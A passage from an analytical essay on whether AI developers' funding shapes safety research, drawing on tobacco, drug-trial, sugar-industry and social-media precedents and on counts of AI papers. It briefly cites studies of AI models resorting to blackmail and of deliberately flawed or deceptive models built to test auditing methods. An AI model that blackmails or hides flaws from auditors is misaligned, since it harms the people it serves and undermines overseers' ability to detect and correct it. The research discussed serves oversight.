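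Schöppl regards these figures as optimistic, because the model contains only nine things to discover and the other agents eventually discover them all. Real research has no such limit, and a field can keep producing sound answers to minor questions for as long as somebody pays for them. The tobacco council's virology grants may be an example. But an outsider can't easily tell which questions are minor. Schöppl's influenced agents know in advance which evidence is least informative, whereas neither a sponsor nor its critics know this in a young field like AI safety.

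### A sponsor that wants to find its faults

None of these models includes a company that gains from knowing the truth about its product, as AI developers sometimes do. If an AI system is easy to trick into helping with a crime, its developer would much rather learn this from a research fellow than from the newspapers.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues distinguish between problems that a company can fix, or admit to at a cost it can survive, such as a recall, and discoveries that leave it no way to keep its profits. Companies routinely find problems of the first kind. Exxon's accurate climate research in the late 1970s was of the second kind, as was the asbestos companies' early knowledge of what their product did to workers' lungs, and in both cases the companies kept quiet.

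For faults that a developer can fix, industrial selection may well have the opposite effect, because the company will pay for methods that make its model look bad. Researchers who are good at breaking models will get more computing time, publish more and train more newcomers, and the field will get better at finding such faults. By the logic of Holman and Bruner's model, this selection favours the truth, though it may slightly exaggerate the problems, since researchers rewarded for finding faults may find some that don't matter.

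The original model fits better where no affordable fix exists. If a line of research threatened to show that nobody could make the next generation of models safe enough to release, a developer would have an obvious reason to fund other researchers. It could decide, as the drug companies did with Winkle, that its money would be better spent elsewhere, without suppressing the work or even disapproving of it. There is no direct evidence that AI developers select researchers in this way, and the simulations can't provide any. Because historians had the tobacco companies' files, Weatherall and colleagues could argue that the companies had used the methods in their model.

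A third possibility requires no bad intentions. The drug companies presumably did not want to sell a drug that killed its buyers. They preferred the heartbeat studies because those were quick and cheap and produced encouraging results, and the whole field then adopted the same measure. AI safety also has quick and cheap measures, such as benchmarks and simulated scenarios. A developer that sincerely wants a safe model could still prefer researchers who use them over researchers who want to spend three years studying what happens when people use the model. That preference does no harm if the tests predict real behaviour well, but if they don't, the field could become very good at improving scores without making models safer.

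The training step in Holman and Bruner's model may fit AI safety better than cardiology. In the model, newcomers tend to copy productive colleagues. Anthropic's fellows learn from the company's researchers, which could spread its preferred methods faster than copying would. But many fellows presumably apply because they already like those methods, and some would have learned them anyway from open papers.

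Philanthropic money won't necessarily correct the balance. A foundation that funds the applicants with the best publication records is behaving like the agency in the simulation, and a fellowship with a large computing budget helps researchers build such a record. The foundation could try to discount papers that a company had paid for, but it would then be discounting some of the best work in the field, and it would find it hard to explain to a young researcher why their excellent paper on jailbreaks should count for less.

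## What happened in medicine and nutrition, where sponsored research was useful?

Drug companies pay for clinical trials because they want to sell drugs, and patients benefit from many of the results. In this respect medicine is a better precedent for AI safety research than the virology that the tobacco council funded, because the sponsored work concerns the sponsor's own product and often helps its users. Medical researchers have also measured the effect of sponsorship more thoroughly than anyone else, because many trials address much the same question and most reports name the sponsor.

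### Drug trials

The main source is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review from Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews medical evidence. Lundh and colleagues last updated it in 2017. The review includes 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Together the papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

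Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to find that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 60 out of 100 independent trials favoured a drug, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 76 out of 100 sponsored trials did. Lundh and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for the first figure and low for the second. Only four papers compared findings on side effects, too few to show whether sponsorship made a difference.

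The sponsored trials looked no worse by the usual standards. The reviewers found no difference in how well researchers randomised patients, concealed the next assignment from the staff enrolling them, followed patients up, or reported all their outcomes. Sponsored trials more often had satisfactory blinding, which keeps people from knowing who gets which treatment. However, the conclusions of sponsored studies matched their results less often. The reviewers concluded that there is an industry bias that the standard checks cannot explain.

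Some of the gap may reflect which drugs are tested rather than bias. A company will usually put a drug through an expensive trial only after earlier tests have gone well, whereas a public body may fund a trial because nobody knows whether the treatment works. But the gap seems to persist when the drug is the same. *Industry-Funded Research and Bias in Food Science* (Rao, 2021) cites a finding by Oostrom that industry-funded trials of a given drug report more positive outcomes.

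A company can influence the result of a well-run trial by choosing the comparison. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes a 2006 overview in which most industry-funded trials compared the sponsor's drug with a placebo, another of the sponsor's own drugs, or a different dose of the same drug. Even a faultless trial of this kind doesn't show whether a competitor's drug is better. An AI developer makes a similar choice when it compares a new safeguard only with its own unprotected model, although that is also a natural first experiment.

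Companies can also choose what to measure and for how long. The heart-rhythm drugs looked good for years because researchers measured heart rhythm instead of deaths. With the arthritis drug Celebrex, the choice came after the data were collected. Its maker sponsored a year-long study, and the published results suggested that it caused fewer side effects than older drugs. Reutlinger reports in *What is Epistemically Wrong with Research Affected by Sponsorship Bias?* that those results covered only the first six months. Over the full year, Celebrex had no advantage over older, cheaper drugs. The journal had printed a favourable editorial alongside the article, and the editorial's writer was furious.

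Researchers have found that other companies also departed from their own plans. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites evidence of mismatches between sponsored trials' protocols and their published reports, including work by Vedula and colleagues on internal documents about the drug gabapentin. A reviewer who has only the published article may well miss such a change, which could be one reason the Cochrane review found no difference in selective reporting.

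A more troubling example concerns bisphenol A, a chemical in food and drink cans that may cause cancer at low doses. Reutlinger cites a 2005 survey by vom Saal and Hughes, in which 90 per cent of publicly funded studies found significant effects of low doses and no industry-funded study did. Many of the industry studies used a strain of rat that scientists knew to be insensitive to similar substances. Two of them also gave some animals DES, an oestrogen already known to cause cancer, as a positive control (a treatment that should produce the effect). The DES had no effect, which suggests that those two experiments could not have revealed a danger from bisphenol A either. The published articles did not mention that DES had been the control, and later industry studies left DES out.

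The rats can't fully explain the difference, because among studies that did not use them, 94 of 98 government-funded studies found effects and none of the eight industry-funded studies did.

AI safety tests can fail in the same way. A developer that searches for deception with a method that can't detect it will find none, however carefully it runs the test. The remedy is also to try the method on a model that researchers know to be deceptive. Anthropic's fellows built AuditBench's 56 models with hidden flaws, which can be used for this kind of check. Company money therefore paid for the type of positive control that the chemical industry's studies left out.

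There is also some evidence that companies judge a product more strictly before they commit to it. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* combined 49 animal studies of statins, which lower cholesterol. The drugs looked more effective in the studies that industry had not sponsored. A plausible reason is that a company wants to know whether a drug will fail before it pays for expensive human trials. Even so, 18 of 19 sponsored studies reached conclusions that favoured the statin, compared with 21 of 28 others, though this difference could be due to chance. If timing matters in AI too, a developer's most candid research may come well before a launch, when a bad result would cost the company less.

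Industry-sponsored trials also favour the sponsor less often when another funder contributes. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covered 409 industry-sponsored trials. Where companies were the only funders, 92 per cent of the trials favoured the sponsor, against 80 per cent where others had contributed. This doesn't prove that co-funders reduced bias, because they may have joined trials of less certain treatments. Publishing the full protocol made no clear difference, as 90 per cent of the trials that did so favoured the sponsor, compared with 84 per cent of the rest.

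### The National Caries Program

In 1966 the US National Institute of Dental Research began planning a programme to eradicate tooth decay within ten years. The evidence against sugar was already strong, and the sugar industry did not deny it. In 1950 the industry's research foundation had written that it wanted to control decay "by methods other than restricting carbohydrate intake".

*Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* reconstructs the industry's actions from 319 internal documents. In 2010, Cristin Kearns of the University of California, San Francisco used a Google search to find them among the papers of Roger Adams, a chemist who had sat on the foundation's scientific advisory board.

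The foundation supported Bertram Cohen at the Royal College of Surgeons of England, who was using monkeys to develop a vaccine against tooth decay and enzymes to break up dental plaque. It gave him $12,000 between 1967 and 1970, while chocolate and confectionery companies provided most of his budget of $120,000 a year. Both lines of research were respectable, and the dental institute had tried them too, although its vaccine had failed in hamsters. A newspaper reported in 1968 that one idea was to mix the enzyme with sugar and sprinkle it on desserts.

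The foundation's access to the institute probably mattered more than its money. In 1968 it appointed Philip Ross, who had recently left the National Institutes of Health, as president and moved its headquarters to Bethesda, near his old employer. In October 1969 it convened its own panel on tooth decay, which included eight of the nine members of the institute's steering committee, which was choosing research priorities that month. The ninth, Robert Fitzgerald, had identified sucrose as the biggest contributor to some kinds of cavity.

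Later that year, the foundation sent the institute a report on what to study. Kearns and her co-authors compared it line by line with the institute's 1971 call for research and found that 78 per cent of the report had gone into the call. In the call, 40 per cent of the lines on research priorities came from the report, about a third of them word for word.

The call covered plaque enzymes, a vaccine, fluoride, sealants and food additives, but not a standard test for ranking foods by how badly they damage teeth. Basil Bibby, a member of the steering committee, had told a workshop in March 1970 that parents needed such a test so they could avoid the most destructive snacks, and nobody there argued against developing one. Even the sugar foundation's panel had recommended studying the question, but the foundation did not include it among its "major approaches". Bibby recalled twenty years later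 that the institute had approved "one or two small research grants" on the subject and hundreds of generous ones on others. Because the institute was the main American funder of dental research, no group in the country had enough money to do the work properly.

In 1978 the Federal Trade Commission proposed restricting advertisements to children for foods that cause tooth decay. Lobbying was a major reason the proposal failed, but people also cited the lack of a standard test for identifying such foods. Researchers agreed on a test in 1985, with help from industry, but only for supporting claims that a product was safe for teeth.

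The programme was nevertheless useful. Fluoride treatments and sealants worked, and the foundation had recommended both. Dental disease among American children fell by more than 30 per cent during the 1970s, though 64 per cent still had some decay. The enzymes failed in human studies, and the institute gave up on adding phosphates to food.

It is less clear how much of the agenda came from the sugar industry. The same scientists sat on both committees, so ideas could have passed in either direction, and some of the matching text may have begun as the institute's own ideas. In September 1969, before either committee met, the institute's scientific director, Richard Greulich, had told a sugar industry symposium that sucrose undeniably caused decay but that eliminating it was impractical as a public health measure. Kearns and her co-authors do not know why the institute took this view. They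 had documents from only one trade association and could not interview the main participants.

The World Sugar Research Organisation criticised their paper in 2015, partly by denying any connection with the old foundation. *Sugar industry criticism of our paper on how they influenced NIH* (Glantz, 2015) cites in reply a 1978 industry document in which the president of the Sugar Association wrote that the foundation had become the World Sugar Research Organisation. Glantz also pointed out that the organisation had not contested the paper's main findings.

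### The less hazardous cigarette

The National Cancer Institute worked with cigarette makers in a similar way at about the same time. It wanted to develop a less hazardous cigarette, and it had sensible reasons to invite the companies onto its planning committee, the Tobacco Working Group. They knew far more about cigarettes than the institute did, and they would have to manufacture any cigarette it developed.

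According to *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*, the tobacco companies used their seats in the group to oppose projects that threatened their business, such as programmes to help people quit. They also withheld what they knew about the biological effects of smoke and about how people smoke, which hampered the institute's research. Judge Kessler cited their conduct in the group when she ruled against them in 2006.

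The institute needed the companies' help to design a cigarette, but not to decide whether to help people quit. It gave them a say in both by putting them on the committee that planned the whole programme. The companies did much more damage to that programme than the sugar industry is known to have done to the dental programme, where government scientists seem to have needed little persuading.

### The dispute over a "sugar conspiracy"

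In 1967 a group of Harvard nutritionists published a review in the *New England Journal of Medicine* of the evidence on diet and heart disease, without disclosing that the sugar foundation had paid for it. Kearns and her colleagues argued that the Harvard group applied a double standard to the evidence against sugar. Some historians think Kearns and her colleagues read too much into the episode.

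*Was there ever really a "sugar conspiracy"?* (Johns and Oppenheimer, 2018) offers a different account of the review. Mark Hegsted, who led the Harvard group, had recently completed a study in which saturated fat raised cholesterol and sugar had little effect. The result dismayed the dairy industry, which had paid for the study. According to CUNY SPH's *Researchers challenge claims that sugar industry shifted blame to fat* (2018), the sugar industry heard of the findings only later, and then paid the scientists to review the literature and elaborate on their theories. Journals did not require funding disclosures at the time, and food companies commonly funded nutrition research, including work by researchers who blamed sugar.

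Kearns, Schmidt and Apollonio (2018) replied in *The sugar industry's influence on policy* that they had never concluded the review changed policy. Johns and Oppenheimer responded that Kearns and her colleagues had told journalists something very similar, and pointed out that nobody had shown the review would have been different without the sugar industry's funding.

Johns and Oppenheimer seem to be right about this, and their argument is a good reason not to treat every grant as a bribe. But industrial selection could still have played a part. The foundation found scientists who already blamed fat and paid them to make their case at greater length in a leading journal. Even if those scientists were sincere, readers would still have heard more from them than from scientists who suspected sugar. Kearns and colleagues also described an episode that is harder to defend. In the 1970s, the foundation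 stopped funding research after preliminary data strengthened the case against sugar, and it did not disclose the data.

### Sponsorship and the choice of questions

These histories can't show how common such influence is. Fabbri and colleagues searched all fields for studies of how company sponsorship affects the choice of research topics, and included 36 in their 2018 review. Nineteen compared the topics of sponsored and other research, and their results suggested that companies prefer work on things they can sell. Seven used internal industry documents, and ten asked researchers about their experiences. Fabbri told the University of Sydney (2018) that industry funding was associated with a shift towards applied, commercial research, but that researchers' opinions of industry's role tended to depend on whether they accepted its money.

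All three kinds of study have weaknesses. Comparing topics can't show what the researchers would have studied without the money. Internal documents tend to come from industries that have faced lawsuits, or from lucky finds like Adams's papers, so they may describe the worst cases. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* points out that researchers who answer surveys may not notice what has influenced them. The paper also cites several studies that found commercial ties had not significantly skewed academic research.

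Food companies seem to favour certain subjects. In another study by Fabbri and colleagues, 40 per cent of the food industry's research projects concerned lack of exercise and 10 per cent concerned highly processed food, according to *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise*. Nestle (2023), a longtime critic of the food industry, writes that trade associations often offer her money for "research to demonstrate the benefits of our product", and that they won't fund proposals that seem unlikely to do so.

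Rao, an economist at the University of Chicago's business school, tested this suspicion on research about whole grains. She paid online workers to read about 3,500 abstracts and rate each one as positive, negative or neutral about health, or as unrelated to it. Companies were no more likely to work on topics where independent research was positive than on topics where it was negative, and they were slightly less likely to work on topics unrelated to health.

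Within a given topic, company-funded abstracts were a little more positive than others. Rao put the difference at 4.1 per cent of the rating scale in her working paper and 3.2 per cent in the published version. The company-funded articles were also cited more often and mentioned randomised designs more often. As with drug trials, the funded work was at least as good by ordinary measures and slightly more favourable to the sponsor.

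Rao's result is evidence against the idea that companies fund only research that makes them look good. But she chose whole grains because everyone agrees that they are healthy, so the companies that sell them have little to hide. Her method also can't detect a question that nobody has studied, because it starts with the keywords of published articles. The same analysis of 1970s dental research would not have revealed the missing test for foods.

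The results for less wholesome products are more worrying, though some of the samples are small. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship* compared reviews of artificially sweetened drinks and body weight. Three of the four reviews sponsored by sweetener companies reported favourable results, compared with one of the 23 independent reviews, even though the two groups scored about the same on quality. In a larger sample, Gary Sacks and colleagues examined 1,461 nutrition articles from 2018 and found industry links in nearly 200. About 55 per cent of the linked articles reported a health benefit from a food product or undermined evidence of harm, according to Scientific American's *Food-Industry-Backed Research Gives Results Funders Want, New Analysis Shows*.

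### How far AI safety resembles these cases

The caries programme is probably the closest precedent for AI safety funding. The sugar industry accepted that sugar harmed teeth and promoted research on reducing the harm, and some of that research succeeded. Research on helping people eat less sugar was missing. The equivalent in AI is research on whether to build or release a model at all.

The comparison is unfair to AI developers in some ways. Dentists in 1971 already had good evidence that eating less sugar would prevent decay, whereas people still disagree about whether delaying a model would make anyone safer. AI developers also pay for the kind of test that the dental programme lacked. Anthropic's fellows compared 16 models in their blackmail study, and the industry's AI Safety Fund supported a benchmark of how much models could help with dangerous work on viruses. But the test for foods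 ended up being used to certify good products without identifying bad ones, and the same could happen to AI tests if companies publicise only their best scores.

Governments are again bringing companies into safety research. AI developers help fund the UK government's Alignment Project, and any public body that wants to test an unreleased model needs the developer's cooperation. Nothing suggests that a developer has tried to block an Alignment Project grant, whereas the cigarette makers opposed research on quitting. It would be harder to know whether a developer was withholding relevant information, a difficulty the cancer institute's scientists also had with the cigarette companies.

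Cochrane's method of counting favourable results would not work well for AI safety. A drug does better or worse than the alternative, but it isn't obvious how to classify the study in which Anthropic's own model resorted to blackmail, because the company now uses that study to advertise its fellowship. A reviewer would find that company money had a great deal of influence if they classed such papers as favourable, and little if they classed them as unfavourable. It is easier to compare the topics that company-funded and other researchers choose.

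## Has company money changed which AI questions get studied?

Several studies have found that research with company ties covers somewhat different topics from other research, both in AI and in the study of social media, but none shows that the money caused the difference. A company might lead researchers to change topic, pick people who already worked on the topics it likes (industrial selection), or pay for work the field was going to do anyway. A simple count of papers would look much the same in each case.

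The studies also measure something slightly different from the outside safety research that AI developers pay for. Some cover all kinds of AI research, and others count papers by the companies' own staff.

### Papers that acknowledge company money

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* is the largest study of funding itself, covering 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. A team at the University of Göttingen searched the papers' acknowledgements for funders and counted any that were neither public nor non-profit as companies, so the figures include companies outside Big Tech. Companies funded 0.6 per cent of the papers in 1998, 4 per cent in 2016, 11 per cent in 2020 and 9 per cent in 2022.

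In the last five years of the period, the median company-funded paper had 86 citations. The median was 44 for papers with public or non-profit funding and 10 for papers that acknowledged no funding. These medians are a safer guide than the team's more dramatic headline comparison, which is that 12 per cent of company-funded papers had a high citation impact, against 4 per cent of papers with other funding. The team calculated those percentages by dividing each group's h-index by its number of papers. (A group has an h-index of 500 if 500 of its papers have at least 500 citations each.) An h-index normally grows more slowly than the number of papers, so this calculation favours the company-funded group, which was about a fifth the size of the other.

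Funding also explains very little of the variation between individual papers. The team reports a correlation of 0.133 and concludes that funding accounts for 13.3 per cent of the variance, but the correct figure is the square of the correlation, which is under 2 per cent. Companies may also earn citations by releasing widely used tools, such as Meta's programming library PyTorch.

The paper's other two claims, that company-funded research is unusually insular and that it neglects older work, are weaker still. Company-funded papers cited other company-funded papers about 2 percentage points more than average, but papers in the other two groups favoured their own group even more. The work that company-funded papers cited was 4.79 years old on average, compared with 5.03 years for unfunded papers, a difference of about three months.

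The team found a modest narrowing of topics. Company-funded papers directed 77 per cent of their citations to the ten fields they cited most, against 75 per cent for papers with other funding and 72 per cent for unfunded ones. The company-funded papers cited more linguistics, while papers with public or non-profit money leaned towards theory. *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020) compares random samples of 1,000 papers with and without company authors, and finds that the company samples were less varied on every measure. Among 188 organisations, companies spread their work less evenly across topics than other institutions did, but results were less consistent on a measure of how far apart the topics were.

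These data end in 2020 and 2022, before Anthropic and OpenAI started their fellowships, and neither study has separate figures for safety research. Acknowledgements also leave out much of the funding and other support, since researchers sometimes forget to mention a grant and may not think to mention free credits.

### Safety research before and after release

Critics often say that AI companies study their models before release and lose interest in what happens afterwards. The main evidence comes from *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, by Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025). They collected 9,439 generative AI papers from January 2020 to March 2025 by staff of five companies and six American universities. With the help of an OpenAI model, they classed 1,178 of these as safety and reliability research and sorted them into eight categories. They divided the credit for papers with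 authors from several institutions.

The companies concentrated on alignment and on testing and evaluation, which mostly take place before release. Research on ethics and bias came almost entirely from the universities. But safety made up a larger share of the companies' papers (16 per cent) than of the universities' (12 per cent).

Strauss and colleagues also report that only 4 per cent of company papers and 6 per cent of university papers dealt with high-risk areas of use, such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. These are percentages of all generative AI papers, not just safety papers. The team searched titles and abstracts for words such as "hospital", "phishing" and "sycophancy" (a model's habit of flattering its users), so the results include papers that are not about safety. Only 18 per cent of the finance papers were about safety. The total number of papers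 also varies between tables, and if the smaller totals are right, the shares are about 5 and 7 per cent.

The gap between companies and universities is small overall but much wider in some areas. Universities published about six papers on medicine for every company paper, and between six and seven on misinformation, compared with a little over two for generative AI as a whole. On accuracy, which includes models making things up, companies published nearly as many papers as universities, 24 to 28. Companies have an obvious commercial reason to study a fault that annoys paying customers. Companies published only six papers on behavioural problems such as flattery and persuasion, and universities published 16. None of these papers examined addiction or emotional attachment to a chatbot.

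Universities neglect these subjects too, so the companies' own preferences can't be the whole explanation. But companies may be partly responsible for the universities' neglect, because they rarely share their records of how people use their models. Strauss and colleagues think this lack of access is a large part of the problem, and it would restrict research even if no company gave grants.

Ahmed, Das and colleagues (2024), in *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research*, found that about a third of the firms that published AI research between 2010 and 2022 had published anything on its ethical, social or legal side. These firms covered fewer topics than academics and wrote less often about moral and environmental questions. But some leading firms published as much of this research as elite universities, so an industry average is a poor guide to any one developer.

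A narrower count allows a rough comparison between the companies and the field. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorts into categories 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, covers 2,328 safety papers that a language model picked out from three leading machine-learning conferences between 2019 and 2026. The categories in the table don't match exactly, and the table omits some, including red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults), which made up 12 per cent of the conference papers.

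| Topic | Three companies, 80 papers | Three conferences, 2,328 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Training from feedback, alignment training and scalable oversight | 39% | 27% |
| Interpretability | 24% | 28% |
| Robustness | 13% | 13% |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 11% | 2% |
| Safety of several AI systems interacting | 0% | 2% |
| Model organisms (models with deliberate flaws) | 1% | 0.2% |
| Controlling models that may be untrustworthy | 0% | 0.4% |

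The two columns are fairly similar, and most of the conference papers had no known link to the organisations that dominate AI safety. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a safety organisation, company or funder on the post's list. In 2026, 150 of 954 did. The number of safety papers grew about a hundredfold, mostly through researchers with no known link to these organisations, and they too chose interpretability and training methods. They may have been copying the companies, whose papers attract far more citations, or they may have chosen the usual topics of machine-learning research. The conferences also select for technical work, so a paper on whether to release a model would probably appear somewhere else.

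Delaney and colleagues also tried to predict which research companies would neglect, by asking what would help the companies' reputations, satisfy regulators or improve their products. They did not expect companies to become much more interested in three topics, including model organisms. Anthropic has since made model organisms a priority for its fellows, who built the 56 flawed models in AuditBench. So company money has expanded research on at least one neglected topic, contrary to a sensible prediction based on commercial incentives.

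### The precedent of social media

The effects of company support have had longer to show in social media research than in AI research. Bak-Coleman and colleagues argued in October 2025 that technology companies had shifted research away from platform design and towards user behaviour. They say a company can do this without fraud, by keeping unwelcome internal findings private, publishing welcome ones, supporting academics whose interests suit it, and withholding the data needed to study other questions.

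Some of this is well documented, including the companies' support for research on "nudges". Four Meta employees told Congress that the company's lawyers had advised researchers against collecting sensitive data, including data about children using its virtual-reality headsets. They also accused Meta of deleting evidence of harm. Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy. But the employees' account concerns research inside the company and doesn't show that academics changed topic.

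The clearest example of a company restricting an academic question is Meta's project with the Center for Open Science, a non-profit. Meta agreed to give four laboratories data about its teenage users, but the laboratories may not ask for the specific posts that teenagers saw or shared. Meta's own research had found that "eating disorder adjacent content" made up 10.5 per cent of what teenagers with body-image problems saw, compared with 3.3 per cent for other teenagers. The four laboratories could not make the same discovery without knowing which posts teenagers saw.

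In 2025, the larger claim that company support had shifted a whole field's focus to users was mostly an inference from examples like these and from analogies, such as fossil-fuel companies' sponsorship of research on personal carbon footprints. The same four researchers published a count three months later.

In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 articles from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals. They looked for authors who had recently taken money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, worked there, or collaborated with their employees. They found such a tie in 49 per cent of the articles, though only 20 per cent disclosed one anywhere in the text. They then grouped the articles into five topics based on shared references.

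In three of the topics (mental health, political behaviour and the analysis of social networks), company ties were about as common as in the whole sample. They were more common in research on why people share misinformation, which included many experiments with false headlines, and less common in research on platform dynamics. There were nearly twice as many articles on misinformation sharing as on platform dynamics, but the misinformation articles received about half as many citations each.

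This pattern matches the 2025 argument's prediction and is the best evidence so far that company support and choice of topic are correlated. But an article counted as having company ties if even one author had a tie to any of the four firms, whether or not the tie was related to the article's subject. The researchers say they can't tell whether companies changed scientists' priorities or supported scientists who already had suitable ones. They also can't tell whether prominent scientists attract companies or company support makes scientists prominent. Another possibility is that experiments with headlines attract psychologists, while research on platform dynamics attracts people who model networks, and companies had other reasons for working with psychologists.

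The researchers also found that a tenth of the authors accounted for 79 per cent of all company support, measured in years. Only 21 per cent of authors had any company tie, so that tenth was nearly half of those with ties. The figure is therefore weaker evidence than it may seem that companies invested in a chosen few.

Company-tied research on social media concentrated on users, whereas AI safety researchers mostly study the model and pay users too little attention, so the social media precedent doesn't apply directly to AI safety. But both fields have relatively little research on how a product's design affects large numbers of people over time. Studying this requires company data, and the findings could cost the company money.

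### Two opposite complaints

Some critics say AI safety money draws attention from present harms to speculative ones. Strauss and colleagues think commercial motives and a philosophy of existential risk have led companies to put "speculative future dangers" ahead of problems with models already in use. Bo and colleagues cite Timnit Gebru, a former Google researcher, and Émile Torres, who object to the field's ties with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Gebru, Torres and other critics think these ties have made AI safety ideologically uniform and excluded outsiders.

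Other critics think the money shifts effort from stopping or limiting AI development to repairing the models. Commenting on the LessWrong post *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, one reader wrote that the share of research devoted to safety was "very unlikely to matter", because the companies were all trying to create something that could kill people. Ahmed and colleagues cite scholars with a milder view, who want the public to debate what companies should not develop or sell.

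These critics would spend the money very differently, but a paper on aligning a future model would disappoint both groups.

The complaint about speculative harms doesn't fit OpenAI's published priorities very well. The OpenAI Safety Fellowship lists ethics and privacy among its areas. OpenAI also suggests work on fairness for its credit programme and has a separate grant for research on children. The complaint fits Anthropic's fellowship better, since one of its areas, scalable oversight, mainly concerns future models. But Anthropic's fellows also work on jailbreaks, which criminals can use today, and the January 2027 intake includes a track on economics and policy. The complaint fits the British government's Alignment Project best.

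Priority lists show what a funder is willing to consider, which may differ from what it pays for. OpenAI could list ethics and then choose only fellows who study the oversight of AI agents. The fellows' finished projects will be better evidence of what the company funds.

The second complaint fits the lists more closely. None of them includes the question of whether to build or release a more capable model, or how a government might limit one, though Anthropic's policy track may have room for it. The omission is unsurprising, since few companies would pay outsiders to argue that they should stop, but it doesn't show that the money drew anyone away from the question. Most of the fellows presumably have technical training, and without a fellowship they would more likely have taken engineering jobs than campaigned for a moratorium.

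Critics can also want both repair and delay. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models a developer that divides its computing power among research on more capable models, safety research and customers. The developer can expand safety research by taking computing power from customers or from capability research. Taking it from capability research also slows development, which gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate before each new capability arrives, although the world then spends longer at each level of risk. If much of that knowledge would accumulate without dedicated computing power, delay helps a good deal and extra computing power adds relatively little. Critics who want a halt could use this to argue against spending more on repair, but they would have to show that safety research advances well without the extra computing power. The paper also cites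 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, as arguing for using the time gained by slower development for safety research.

### Other reasons for the same agenda

Researchers might choose technical topics without encouragement from companies. *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning* (2016) reports interviews with people who had moved from universities to companies. Many said they did fundamentally the same type of research as before, although those at start-ups had become more focused on applications. The interviews are ten years old, but the answers fit the idea that companies hire researchers who already share their interests.

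Technical problems are also quicker to work on. When Bo and colleagues asked researchers what kept them from studying people, lack of time scored highest, at 2.6 on a scale from 0 to 4, ahead of lack of money at 2.3. One interviewee said a colleague running a large study of people wanted to go back to benchmarks, where "you can spend a few months and get a good result". Supervisors can also strongly influence what gets studied. A doctoral student described disguising an interest in AI's social effects as ordinary AI research because their supervisor cared only about improving benchmark scores and building more capable systems. Many of the survey's respondents came from a single conference, and most were academics, so it provides little evidence about people inside companies.

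Philanthropists have agendas too. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, appears in the acknowledgements of 120 of the conference safety papers, while the next most common philanthropic funder appears in ten. Its preferences may have shaped the field at least as much as any company's fellowship has. The two influences are hard to separate because, as Delaney and colleagues point out, the founders of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind were themselves motivated by large-scale risks from AI. A foundation and a company that both fund interpretability may have got the idea from the same people.

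A company can also influence a research agenda without paying for any of the recommended research. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a field-wide agenda for protecting AI systems, has three co-authors from Irregular, a firm that sells security testing to AI developers and governments. The three helped design the method for choosing the priorities. The paper discloses that several of its recommendations match Irregular's services and could expand the market for them. The sugar industry's foundation was in a similar position when it advised on dental research in 1969. Irregular's staff presumably know a lot about AI security. Readers can allow for the declared interest, but they can't tell which priorities a different group would have chosen.

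### Comparing winners with near-misses

A better test would compare people who narrowly won company funding with people who narrowly missed it. If a programme funds its 50 highest-scoring applicants, those ranked 45th and 55th are probably much alike, separated only by small chance differences in scoring. If the winners later spend more of their time on the company's favoured topics than the near-misses do, the award is the likely reason. Judges who don't know who won should classify the papers by topic, along with each person's work from before the application.

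The main obstacle is that too few people fall near the cutoff. If 40 per cent of applicants who narrowly missed an award went on to work on the favoured topics, and an award raised this to 60 per cent, a study would need roughly 100 people on each side of the cutoff to have a good chance of detecting the difference. It would need nearly 400 on each side to detect a rise from 40 to 50 per cent. Anthropic has had just over 200 fellows, most of whom were probably not close to the cutoff, so several programmes would have to pool their records. The study should also leave out papers written during the fellowship, since fellows spend those four months on their fellowship project.

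A study that also covered philanthropic programmes would show whether company money has a different effect from other money. Constellation would be a good place to start, because it handles applications for Anthropic's fellowship and also runs its own fellowship.

Even a large study of this kind would miss some forms of influence. It compares only people who applied, so it can't detect an effect on those who read the list of topics and decided not to apply, or on those who rewrote their proposals to suit it. To measure those effects, researchers would need the rejected proposals and some record of what applicants had wanted to do before they saw the call. The comparison would also fail if applicants who narrowly missed funding copied the work of those who received it, because the two groups would then look the same even if the company had redirected the entire field.

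## What does reliance on a company's models, money and jobs do to outside researchers?

Outside researchers rely on technology companies for models and data that nobody else has, and often for money or their next job. Companies have clearly limited what outsiders could examine and publish. It is much harder to show that researchers keep quiet for fear of losing a grant or a job. But one of the best-known evaluators of AI models has admitted that its need for good relations with companies affected what it published.

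### Meta's 2020 election study

In 2020 Facebook, now Meta, agreed to let academics study how its platforms affected that year's American presidential election. It chose two of them, Talia Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University, and they recruited 15 others. Meta paid for the data collection but did not pay the academics, who registered their plans in advance and had the final say over the papers' content. The company could check drafts for breaches of privacy or other legal duties, but it could not veto a finding. As written, these terms are better than those of the AI fellowships, which don't publish any rule on who approves a paper.

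However, only Meta's employees could handle the raw data on individual users, and an experiment on people's feeds could go ahead only if Meta agreed to run it. Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, the project's independent observer, called this "independence by permission" in *Science* in 2023. He thought the research was rigorous and the findings trustworthy, but he did not recommend the project as a model for others. The academics could ask only for data they knew about, and Meta's staff knew far more about what data the company had.

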